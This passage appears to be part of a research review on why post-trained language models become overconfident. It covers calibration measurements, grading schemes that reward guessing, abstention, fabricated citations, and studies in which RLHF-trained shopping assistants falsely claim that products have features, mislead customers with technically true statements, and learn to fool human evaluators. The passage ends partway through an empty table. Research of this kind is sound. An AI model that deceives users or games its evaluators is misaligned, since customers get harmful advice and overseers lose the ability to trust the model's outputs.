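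| Assistant | Source of confidence | TriviaQA error | SciQ error | TruthfulQA error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Answer probability | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| GPT-4 | Stated, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| GPT-4 | Stated, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | Answer probability | 0.074 | 0.216 | 0.432 |
| Claude 1 | Stated, one guess | 0.049 | 0.265 | 0.440 |
| Claude 1 | Stated, four guesses | 0.075 | 0.151 | 0.372 |

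Asking GPT-4 to state its confidence helped on all three tests, and asking it for four guesses cut its calibration error on SciQ by about three quarters. Claude 1 gained much less. Its stated confidence was also worse than its answer probabilities at picking out which answers to keep. On SciQ, the score for accuracy when the model answers only the questions it is surest of was 0.79 using answer probabilities and 0.66 using the confidence stated with a single guess.

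These results fit the objection, because stated confidence carried some information about correctness that the spread of sampled answers did not. The results don't show that RLHF left the belief undamaged, because Tian and colleagues did not compare stated confidence before and after RLHF. An error of 0.35 on common misconceptions is also far too large to rely on.

The advantage of stated confidence has not carried over to smaller open models. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, repeated the comparison on four datasets with five assistants of 7 to 9 billion parameters, reading the token probabilities directly. The average calibration error was 0.433 for stated confidence and about 0.31 for answer probability. One reason, described in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), is that assistants of about this size gave near-maximum confidence more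 than 90% of the time when asked for a percentage, whether or not they were right.

Kim and Kang also found that answer probability depends heavily on the text before the answer. The models' answers had an average probability of 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced them. Using that prompt also raised the AUROC of answer probability from 0.568 to 0.757, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence in both cases. In 8 of 20 settings, it changed which of the two measures had the lower calibration error. This sensitivity also complicates comparisons of a base model with its assistant, because the two usually receive different prompts.

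### Which stage of training does the damage

An early experiment suggested that instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on instructions and responses) harms calibration more than the step after it, RLHF, which usually gets the blame. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tracked LLaMA-7B's calibration through instruction tuning and then RLHF with PPO, testing it on predicting ordinary text, recalling facts from Wikipedia, and MMLU. Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, and more so with each pass through the data. Synthetic instructions from the Alpaca dataset, which closely resemble one another, did more harm than varied ones written by volunteers. Three subsequent rounds of PPO caused no significant further decline.

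That is good evidence that RLHF isn't the only cause of poor calibration, but weak evidence that RLHF is harmless. GPT-4, rather than people, ranked the training answers. The researchers also ran PPO with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They had found that LoRA limits the damage from instruction tuning, so PPO might have done more damage if it had been free to change the model more.

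In the Mistral-7B lineage that Nakkiran and colleagues examined, the base model and the supervised fine-tuned version were both fairly well calibrated, but the version that then went through DPO was significantly overconfident. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that DPO produced the worst calibration of the methods it compared.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) explain in *Know When You're Wrong* why the training methods should affect a model's probabilities differently. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so it pulls the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its data. Reinforcement learning weights each answer by its advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the expected reward. An answer with even a slight advantage gains probability at every update, and over many updates its probability approaches 1. DPO widens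 the gap between preferred and rejected answers without regard to how probable either should be.

The researchers tested this by training Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same seven tasks. For multiple-choice tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option relative to the others. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes".

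| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised fine-tuning was clearly the best of the three methods. According to the abstract, the other two, DPO and GRPO (a relative of PPO), "degraded confidence reliability", but on average only DPO's AUROC got worse. Both lowered the calibration error, partly because accuracy rose. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so most of any damage may have happened before the experiment. The experiment also didn't include human feedback. GRPO used right-or-wrong rewards, and DPO's rejected answers were random wrong options or, on open questions, empty text.

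On TriviaQA without reference documents, Xie and colleagues sorted answers into ten equal groups by confidence. After GRPO, a group that was 44% accurate had an average confidence of 0.011, and the next group, which was 67% accurate, had an average of 0.959. After supervised fine-tuning, groups that were 44% and 64% accurate had average confidences of 0.457 and 0.644. The GRPO model had learned to choose "Yes" or "No" with near-certainty, switching from "No" to "Yes" at about the point where "Yes" became more likely to be correct. The forum objection implies this behaviour in a model that is rewarded for the right choice.

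Zhu and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning damages calibration, while Xie and colleagues found that it repairs it. The difference probably lies in the data. Zhu and colleagues used Alpaca, which trains a style of response and has little to do with how often the model is right about a given fact. Xie and colleagues trained on correct answers from the benchmarks they later tested on, and on answers labelled right or wrong. Training with a proper scoring rule moves a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training data, so it improves calibration only if those data record how often answers like the model's are correct.

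### Measurements on newer open models

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five open base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with the assistants built from them, on 22,267 factual questions. Calibration error rose in every pair, from 0.018 to 0.262 in LLaMA-3.1-8B. Wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence, averaged over the answer's tokens, became 10 to 35 times as common, rising from at most 0.5% of the base models' answers to between 2.5% and 9.3% of the assistants'.

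Lower accuracy accounts for part of the increase in calibration error. LLaMA-3.1-8B answered 55.3% of questions correctly before post-training and 45.6% after. If the post-trained model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence rose from roughly 55% to 72%. In that case, about two fifths of the increase in error came from worse answers and the rest from higher confidence.

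Huang and colleagues also gave three assistants the same bare prompts as their base models, to separate the effect of the chat format from that of the changed weights. LLaMA-3-8B made 18 near-certain errors as a base model, 637 as an assistant in its chat format, and 108 as an assistant with a bare prompt. Removing the format therefore removed 85% of the increase, compared with 66% for Qwen3-8B and 49% for Mistral-7B. These results suggest that the format accounts for about half or more of the increase, although Huang and colleagues attribute most of the overconfidence to the weights. The weights still matter, since the assistants made near-certain errors 4 to 14 times as often as their base models even with bare prompts, and the format has its effect only because training taught the models to answer in a particular way when it is present.

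In one model lineage with public checkpoints, supervised fine-tuning narrowed the spread of possible answers, and preference training then widened the lead of the most probable one. The proposed explanation is that the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers grows, however large it already is. This applies when the data contain only one verdict on each pair; if raters disagree about the same pair, the loss has a minimum at a finite gap, as it does for a reward model. Over ten passes of DPO, a Mistral-7B assistant's calibration error rose from 0.282 after the first pass to 0.410 after the last, but Qwen3-8B showed no such runaway growth.

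Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no comparable measurements on the leading commercial models in the public reports they checked, and outsiders cannot repeat the GPT-4 comparison without access to the base models.

### Lost knowledge or changed expression

Sharpened probabilities are well documented in open models, especially after DPO. There is less evidence that post-training destroys knowledge. The assistants that Huang and colleagues tested were 8 to 11 points less accurate than their base models. But accuracy stayed roughly stable in Zhu and colleagues' experiments and rose under all three of Xie and colleagues' methods. Very heavy optimisation does appear to reduce knowledge. Over the ten passes of DPO, the Mistral assistant's accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%.

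When a model is confidently wrong, the right answer is usually not hidden in its internal activations. Huang and colleagues examined Mistral-7B's near-certain errors layer by layer and found that the correct answer's token ranked first in only about 4% of cases, in both the base model and the assistant. Simple classifiers trained on the activations did not find the correct answer either. This is evidence against a hidden correct answer, but a model can lack the right answer and still carry a signal that its answer is doubtful.

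There is some evidence of such a signal. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that in Gemma, an open model from Google, activations just after the answer explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence beyond what the answer's token probabilities could explain. Stated confidence in that model therefore reflects more than answer probability. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the stated confidence of GPT-4o and three other models had calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.27. Rescaling it with a curve fitted on other questions reduced these to between 0.005 and 0.032. This reduction is weak evidence of a useful signal, because rescaling could also correct an uninformative one by giving every answer the same confidence, like the flat assistant in the earlier example. But the models' stated confidence also helped predict when they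 would abstain, beyond what their answer probabilities could predict.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked how well a 7-billion-parameter model recalled items from its prompt over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's recall fell from 59% to 51%, while the accuracy of a classifier reading its activations showed no clear decline. Output can therefore get worse without a detectable loss of the information behind it, although the study did not measure confidence.

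Whether anyone can use the surviving information depends on their access to the model. Before the extra training, Qwen3-4B's average confidence rounded to 1.000 in each of the top six groups of TriviaQA answers, although their accuracy ranged from 45% to 94%. The unrounded probabilities still ranked the groups correctly, so a developer who can read them could rescale them. A user who applies the 0.909 threshold from the earlier example would accept all six groups and be right only 74% of the time. Repeated sampling would not help much if every sample gave the same answer. Huang and colleagues found that disagreement among sampled answers separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 in assistants.

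## Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Marking answers against a key doesn't reward confident wording, so the biases of raters and reward models don't affect the score. It can still teach a model to guess, because it usually gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer.

### Guessing with a perfect grader

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests of language models reward guessing because they award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Guessing therefore scores better on average whenever p is above zero, even when the guess is a randomly chosen date for someone's birthday.

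Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the rest. One abstains on the 40 it doesn't know and scores 60. The other guesses, makes 30 errors and scores 70, so a leaderboard ranks it first. If the grading deducted 3 points for each error, the first model would still score 60 and the second would score −20.

Something similar happens with real models. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the argument published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. It was still slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

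### Errors that begin in pretraining

The incentive to guess matters only if models often lack the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that base models will write false statements even if their training text contains only true ones. Their proof relates writing a valid statement to the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

Take a set of plausible statements, of which |V| are valid and |E| are errors. Build a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any base model can serve as a judge in this test, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Kalai and colleagues prove that

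rate of errors in the model's writing ≥ 2 × (share of test items misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ is the difference between the share of real text above the threshold and the share of the model's output above it. A false statement that the model accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model will sometimes write it. True statements that the model rejects lead to errors less directly. If δ is small, the model's output contains about as much below-threshold text as real text does. Valid statements below the threshold can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, so the rest of its below-threshold text must be errors.

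Judging is hardest for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of past observations that occurred only once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. Kalai and colleagues use it to set a minimum error rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts a correction for limited data, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, which is 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 for a hundred million. A simple learner that memorises the facts it has seen and guesses the others comes close to this minimum.

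Better models can avoid other kinds of error. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one. But a model cannot work out someone's birthday by reasoning if the training text never mentioned it.

The floor applies only when δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small because, if δ were not zero, rescaling the above-threshold probabilities would reduce the pretraining loss. This is a narrower version of Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation of why base models are calibrated. But δ is measured at only one threshold, and it compares the model's output with real text, not its confidence with its accuracy. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors and has a large δ. Post-training can therefore take a model below the floor by teaching it to abstain, and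 the model can still report its confidence accurately.

### What benchmarks give for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards, including GPQA (graduate-level science), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help solve the problem gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with flaws such as factual errors gets 5 or 6, so an honest "I don't know" can score below a partly false answer. The sample is small, and some less prominent tests do give credit for expressing uncertainty. In BBQ, a test of social bias, the correct answer to many questions is that the answer can't be determined.

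The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions, deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error, and give 0 for abstaining. The deduction is 3 points at a target of 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. The target is the decision threshold, so a model told the target does best by answering only when its confidence is above it, whatever the target is. If the instructions leave out the penalty, a model tuned for one penalty will do badly under another.

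The 2026 paper tests whether stating penalties changes which techniques look worth adopting. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice each and abstained when their two answers disagreed. This cut errors but also lowered accuracy, so the technique does worse under ordinary scoring. When the instructions stated the scoring, it beat plain answering for every model at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. At zero penalty, however, the researchers had the models choose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining, so that result is not evidence for abstention.

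### The same incentive in training

RLVR builds the same incentive into training. GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR, samples a group of responses to each question and gives each one an advantage of (r − m)/σ, where r is its reward and m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage determines whether training raises or lowers the response's probability. Suppose one of eight responses is right, five are wrong and two are "I don't know".

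| Response | Advantage with no penalty | Advantage when an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +2.65 | +1.68 |
| Wrong | −0.38 | −0.76 |
| "I don't know" | −0.38 | +1.07 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, training discourages "I don't know" just as much as a wrong answer. If none of the eight responses is right, they all get the same reward and the update has no effect, so training doesn't restore the habit of abstaining on questions that are too hard. With the penalty, training makes abstaining more likely, which is the better policy here because the model is right in only one of six attempts.

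### A conflict between accuracy and calibration

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that training for accuracy can also work against calibration. Let R be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, let φ be the model's confidence in that response, and let c be its average confidence. One gradient points towards higher accuracy, and the other towards a lower calibration loss ℓ. Their inner product, in a metric that measures steps by how much they change the model's output, is

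−(∂ℓ/∂c) × Cov(R, φ).

If the model is overconfident, lowering c reduces the loss, so ∂ℓ/∂c is positive. If the model's confident responses are also right more often, the covariance is positive too. The product is then negative, and a small step towards either goal moves the model away from the other. The model lowers its average confidence by giving confident responses less often, and those are the responses most likely to be right.

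This derivation treats the accuracy inside the calibration loss as a fixed target, but training raises it. By the same formulas, a step that raises accuracy by 1 point raises average confidence by at most 1 point, and usually by much less. Training for accuracy alone would therefore narrow the gap if φ stayed fixed. But answer probabilities change, because training concentrates the model's output on fewer responses. The conflict is a good reason not to correct confidence by changing which answers the model gives, but it does not explain why RLVR makes models overconfident.

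The proposed remedy, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), has the model write its reasoning and answer before its confidence. The right-or-wrong reward trains only the reasoning and answer tokens. A separate reward trains only the confidence tokens, and it is higher the closer the stated confidence is to a target that combines the correctness of the response with the share of correct responses in its group.

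The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-8B with its built-in reasoning mode off. RLCR is an earlier method that adds a Brier penalty to the reward.

| Method | Source of confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Answer probability | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 |
| GRPO | Answer probability | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 |
| Starting model | Stated | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 |
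| GRPO | Stated | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 |
| RLCR | Stated | 56.5% | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| DCPO | Stated | 60.8% | 0.128 | 0.126 |

The last column covers only groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. Its values in the first two rows are larger than the calibration error, which the paper's formula doesn't allow, so the researchers probably averaged over only those groups.

GRPO lowered calibration error on both measures as accuracy rose, although Ma and colleagues describe RLVR as severely damaging calibration. Overconfidence grew in the answer probabilities but shrank in stated confidence. The clearer damage was to how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, as its AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.532, barely better than chance.

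DCPO improves on RLCR mainly in accuracy, by 4.3 points, since their calibration errors are close. On three coding benchmarks, it matched GRPO's accuracy (51.5% against 51.4%) and cut calibration error from 0.287 to 0.175. When the tokens were not separated, accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks fell to 57.3% and calibration error doubled to 0.258.

DCPO's confidence reward is still not a proper scoring rule, because it uses the absolute distance from a target that depends partly on whether the individual response was right. Suppose the model gets a question right 70% of the time, cannot tell its good attempts from its bad ones, and the target weights group and individual correctness equally. The target is 0.85 for right attempts and 0.35 for wrong ones, so the model maximizes its average reward by always stating 85% confidence. DCPO also leaves the incentive to guess in place, so the model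 still answers every question and somebody else has to decide which answers to discard.

### Questions that have no answer

Sometimes abstaining is the only correct response. A question such as "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" cannot be answered without the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions lacked essential details, and others rested on false premises or asked about things nobody knows. A small language model judged whether each response abstained, and agreed with human labels on 88% of a checked sample.

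On questions they should have declined to answer, two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less often on average than the ordinary assistants they were built from. This held even in mathematics and science, where their accuracy on answerable questions had improved. They often made up missing details. Their reasoning sometimes expressed doubt before they gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally detect that a problem has no solution but do not state this in their answers.

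Both models were trained on reasoning written by other models, so their results are indirect evidence about RLVR. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, an open model family with a public checkpoint after each stage of training. Abstention generally improved through supervised fine-tuning and DPO on preference data, then got worse after RLVR. The exception was questions with missing context, on which abstention had already dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. In this family, then, preference training did not cause the decline in abstention.

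The results are for models from 2024 and early 2025. Developers could fix part of the problem without penalising errors. If the training data included unanswerable questions and the grader counted "this cannot be answered" as right, ordinary right-or-wrong rewards would teach models to recognise such questions. That would not help with questions that have answers the model doesn't know. A system prompt describing when to abstain also helped, without making the models much more likely to abstain on answerable questions.

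### Fake citations as a test case

A model may invent a reference because it cannot recall a real one or because training rewarded answers that look well sourced. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tried to separate these explanations and registered the hypotheses and analysis before querying any model. Naboulsi put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to 12 open checkpoints, which covered three base models and the stages of their post-training. A third of the questions concerned well-known works, a third concerned obscure but real ones, and a third had no correct citation.

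A model that invents references only because it cannot recall real ones should behave similarly on obscure and unanswerable questions, since it can't supply a real citation for either. Naboulsi predicted that, if reward was responsible, post-training would raise fabrication most steeply on the obscure questions. Fabrication on those questions did rise, from 4.8% of responses in base models to 56.7% at the last stage, but it rose about as steeply for well-known works. The odds ratio for the predicted difference was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21), and adding three more checkpoints did not change the conclusion.

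Much of the overall rise in fabrication comes from models citing sources more often. Base models gave citations in 5% to 21% of responses, and the final models in 76% to 84%. Fabrication rose most steeply during supervised fine-tuning, before any reward entered training, and RLVR barely changed how often the two Tülu models cited. This suggests that the rise came more from imitating well-sourced answers than from right-or-wrong rewards.

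Asking for at least two citations raised fabrication from 34% to 74% in post-trained models and lowered it from 9% to 1% in base models. Asking post-trained models for a long answer without mentioning sources had a much smaller effect, so length does not explain the rise. Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, and it preferred post-trained output 86% of the time, mainly because that output cited more. A careless grader would therefore reward fake citations, but the study does not show that any developer used one. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", because models that simply follow instructions could produce the same results. Settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

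### Benchmarks that penalise errors

At least one prominent benchmark now deducts points for wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* asks 6,000 difficult factual questions and scores +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. At its November 2025 launch, all but three of the models tested gave more wrong answers than right ones. DeepLearning.AI's article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that version 4.0 of the firm's general Intelligence Index added this test and dropped three others, including MMLU-Pro, which gives no credit for abstaining. The net score Anthropic reports for Claude Mythos 5.1 also counts errors against the model.

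Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026) shows how much the penalty for wrong answers affects the ranking. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it gets 22% of questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54. When it doesn't give a right answer, it gives a wrong one 11% of the time, so it gets about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong.

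| Points lost per error | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 10 | −152 | about +13 |

The last row assumes that neither model would change its behaviour if told about the larger penalty. With a penalty of 1, the threshold is only 0.5, so even a good net score is weak evidence that a model is cautious enough for decisions where an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good.

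Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of a model's failures that are wrong answers. A low rate can be misleading because a model can achieve it by abstaining on almost everything. The lowest rate on an earlier version of the test was 1%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page. It came from MiniCPM5-1B, which, judging by its name, has only about a billion parameters.

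### Whether new scoring would change the models

Kalai and colleagues expect that changing benchmarks will change models, because developers use benchmark scores to choose data, algorithms and which model to release. Some evidence is consistent with this. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro. About a year later, Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% on a newer version of the test. The newer version has different questions, but they are unlikely to account for so large a drop. The timing does not show that the benchmark caused the drop, since Google had other reasons to reduce errors.

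A benchmark's scoring also doesn't determine the training reward. A developer can report a net score and still run RLVR with a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else, or add a penalty for wrong answers in training even if no benchmark requires it. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's published guidance ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but the guidance doesn't quantify the differences.

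Users may not want more abstention either. The consistency check in the 2026 experiment withheld some right answers as well as wrong ones, and Artificial Analysis accepts that attempts which might fail are useful in work such as coding new features. A programmer who can run tests loses little by trying a bad suggestion, but someone asking about a drug dose may have no way to check the answer. Using the same penalty for every question would make a model too cautious for the programmer or too bold for the patient. This is the strongest argument for stating the target with each question, although people rarely state one when they ask for help.

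## When feedback comes before the outcome

People who ask an assistant which television, treatment or pension to choose usually find out later whether the advice was good. Raters score the advice as soon as they have read it, when they have no outcome to check it against. Their scores therefore depend on how well they expect the choice to turn out, and the assistant's answer influences that expectation.

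### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, separate the value that advice seems to have when the conversation ends from the value it can be expected to have in practice. Let z be the user's state of mind after the conversation, including what they now believe. Let u(s, z) be the total benefit they can expect, with later benefits discounted, if the world is in state s and they act on z. Then

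foresight value = Σ b(s|z) u(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ P(s) u(s, z),

where both sums run over the possible states of the world. The user, having heard the advice, gives state s a probability of b(s|z). P(s) comes from a separate prediction that ignores the conversation. Advice affects both values by changing what the user does, but only the foresight value also rises when the advice makes the user more optimistic.

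Suppose a customer needs an 8K television, and the only television in the shop has a 30% chance of being 8K. Buying it is worth 1 if it is 8K and −1 if it isn't, and leaving without it is worth 0. If the assistant reports the 30% chance, the customer leaves, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If the assistant asserts that the television is 8K and the customer becomes 95% sure of it, the customer buys. The foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and the hindsight value is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40.

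The exaggeration does harm here because it raises the customer's estimate of the chance of 8K above 0.5, the threshold for buying. If the true chance were 80%, the customer would buy either way, and the exaggeration would raise the foresight value from 0.60 to 0.90 but leave the hindsight value at 0.60. A rater who scores the conversation as it ends rewards the exaggeration in both cases.

### Satisfied customers with the wrong television

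Liang and colleagues tested this with assistants that advised on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each request concerned one of ten categories, such as laptops or Italian restaurants, with three options that each had a price and eight features. The assistant could see a table of the features, some marked as unspecified, but the customer had to ask the assistant about the features.

The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, chose one option or none, and rated one of two conversations as more satisfactory. The researchers collected 10,000 such comparisons in each setting, used them to train some assistants with PPO and others with DPO, and tested the results on 1,200 further cases.

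True utility is defined as 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase lacks the required feature. Otherwise, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,000 when $800 would have been enough gets 0.8. Satisfaction is a rating from 1 to 5, rescaled to between −1 and 1.

In the shop, satisfaction rose throughout training on immediate feedback while true utility fell below zero. Satisfaction also rose while utility fell in the restaurant and course settings. The remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), delays the feedback. The customer makes a choice, a model simulates what happens next, and the rater compares the conversations only after that. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B in the shop.

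| Training method | When the rater gave feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Right after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After an outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Right after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After an outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.35 | 0.18 |

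A utility of −0.71 means at least 71% of customers bought something without the feature they had asked for, because no other result scores below zero. A developer who compared these assistants only by satisfaction would have released the worst one.

In one test, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K. Two models had it, at $1,860 and $1,438, and a third, at $1,010, had no resolution listed. The assistant trained on immediate feedback told the customer that the $1,010 model had 8K, and the customer bought it. The assistant trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 model. In another case, where no option had 8K, the first assistant claimed that two did, while the second said that none did.

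### The same assistants with human customers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people. Each person shopped in one of ten scenarios with a version of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO. Half used the assistant trained on immediate feedback, and half used the one trained with hindsight. Participants rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the service again, and decided whether to keep the purchase.

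| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before learning the outcome, people rated the two assistants almost equally. For the assistant trained on immediate feedback, these early ratings had no significant correlation with true utility, so a developer could not use them to tell who had received good advice.

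The training used feedback from Llama-3.1-70B instead of people. As a check, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and the model's preference matched the majority's in all ten. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a model that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match it all ten times about 5% of the time. Deception is also unusually easy in the study, because customers can't check a feature before they buy.

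### What simulated outcomes can correct

Hindsight simulation works even with an inaccurate simulator because the assistant's answer cannot change the simulated facts. An assistant that says a television has 8K resolution gains nothing if the simulated buyer finds that it doesn't. The method removes the incentive to mislead, but it doesn't correct the assistant's honest mistakes. If the assistant and the simulator both wrongly treat a drug as safe, the simulated patient recovers and the rater approves of the advice.

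The simulation must also run long enough. Liang and colleagues show that a rater who sees N steps of the outcome compares two pieces of advice as if they had seen all of it, apart from an error in the difference in value of at most

γ^(N+1) (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount per step and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards possible in one step. The bound halves about every 7 steps when γ is 0.9 but only about every 69 steps when γ is 0.99. Advice with distant consequences, such as how to invest a pension, therefore needs a much longer simulation than the choice of a television.

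In the main experiments, customers learned only about the product they had bought, so their feedback could miss false claims about the others. One customer asked for the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant trained with hindsight recommended a $950 model as the only suitable option, although a $770 model also had adjustable racks. The customer got a working dishwasher and, unaware of the cheaper one, had no reason to complain. Real customers often give equally incomplete feedback because they seldom learn what the alternatives would have been like.

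### From "not specified" to "yes"

The follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examines how the shopping assistants' claims changed. Its title uses Harry Frankfurt's term, as DeVilling's argument did. Each scenario had three versions, in which the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or came with no information about it. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the feature was present or expressed uncertainty about it.

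| Feature, as listed for the assistant | Claimed present, before RLHF | Claimed present, after | Expressed uncertainty, before | Expressed uncertainty, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 26.3% | 6.3% |

Before RLHF, the assistant usually expressed uncertainty when it lacked the information. Afterwards, it usually told customers what they hoped to hear. The odds of a false or unsupported "yes" rose about 21-fold when the feature the customer wanted was unspecified and about 16-fold when it was absent.

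The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the features and treated the probabilities of its answers as its beliefs. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between those beliefs and what it told customers. At 0, claims follow beliefs exactly, and at 1, the two are unrelated. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly stopped reporting what it knew, rather than become confused about the products. The result supports that reading, although answer probabilities are an imperfect measure of belief because they depend on the prompt.

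Paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, became the most harmful of the four habits studied. The estimated loss of utility from paltering rose from 0.49 to 0.89, while the loss from unverified claims stayed at a little over 0.5. A fact-checker who examined each sentence separately would miss paltering.

The effects were much smaller outside the shop. On a broader test with 100 assistant roles, all four habits became more common by only 8% to 10%, compared with 27% to 58% in the shop. A language model labelled the texts, and people often disagreed about which labels applied, so small differences are weak evidence. The experiments show that training on satisfaction can produce this behaviour, but not how much of it ordinary assistants learn from broader and better-checked feedback.

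### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines whether training for approval makes errors harder for people to catch. In one task, Llama-2-7B answered questions about stories of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained one reward model on human judgements of such arguments and another on general preferences from the website Chatbot Arena. In the other task, they rewarded a coding model when its programs passed the two simplest tests. This imitated their evaluators, who usually tried only a few simple tests.

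People then judged 250 outputs from each model before and after RLHF. They had three minutes for each answer about a story and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after | Evaluators' error rate, before | Evaluators' error rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
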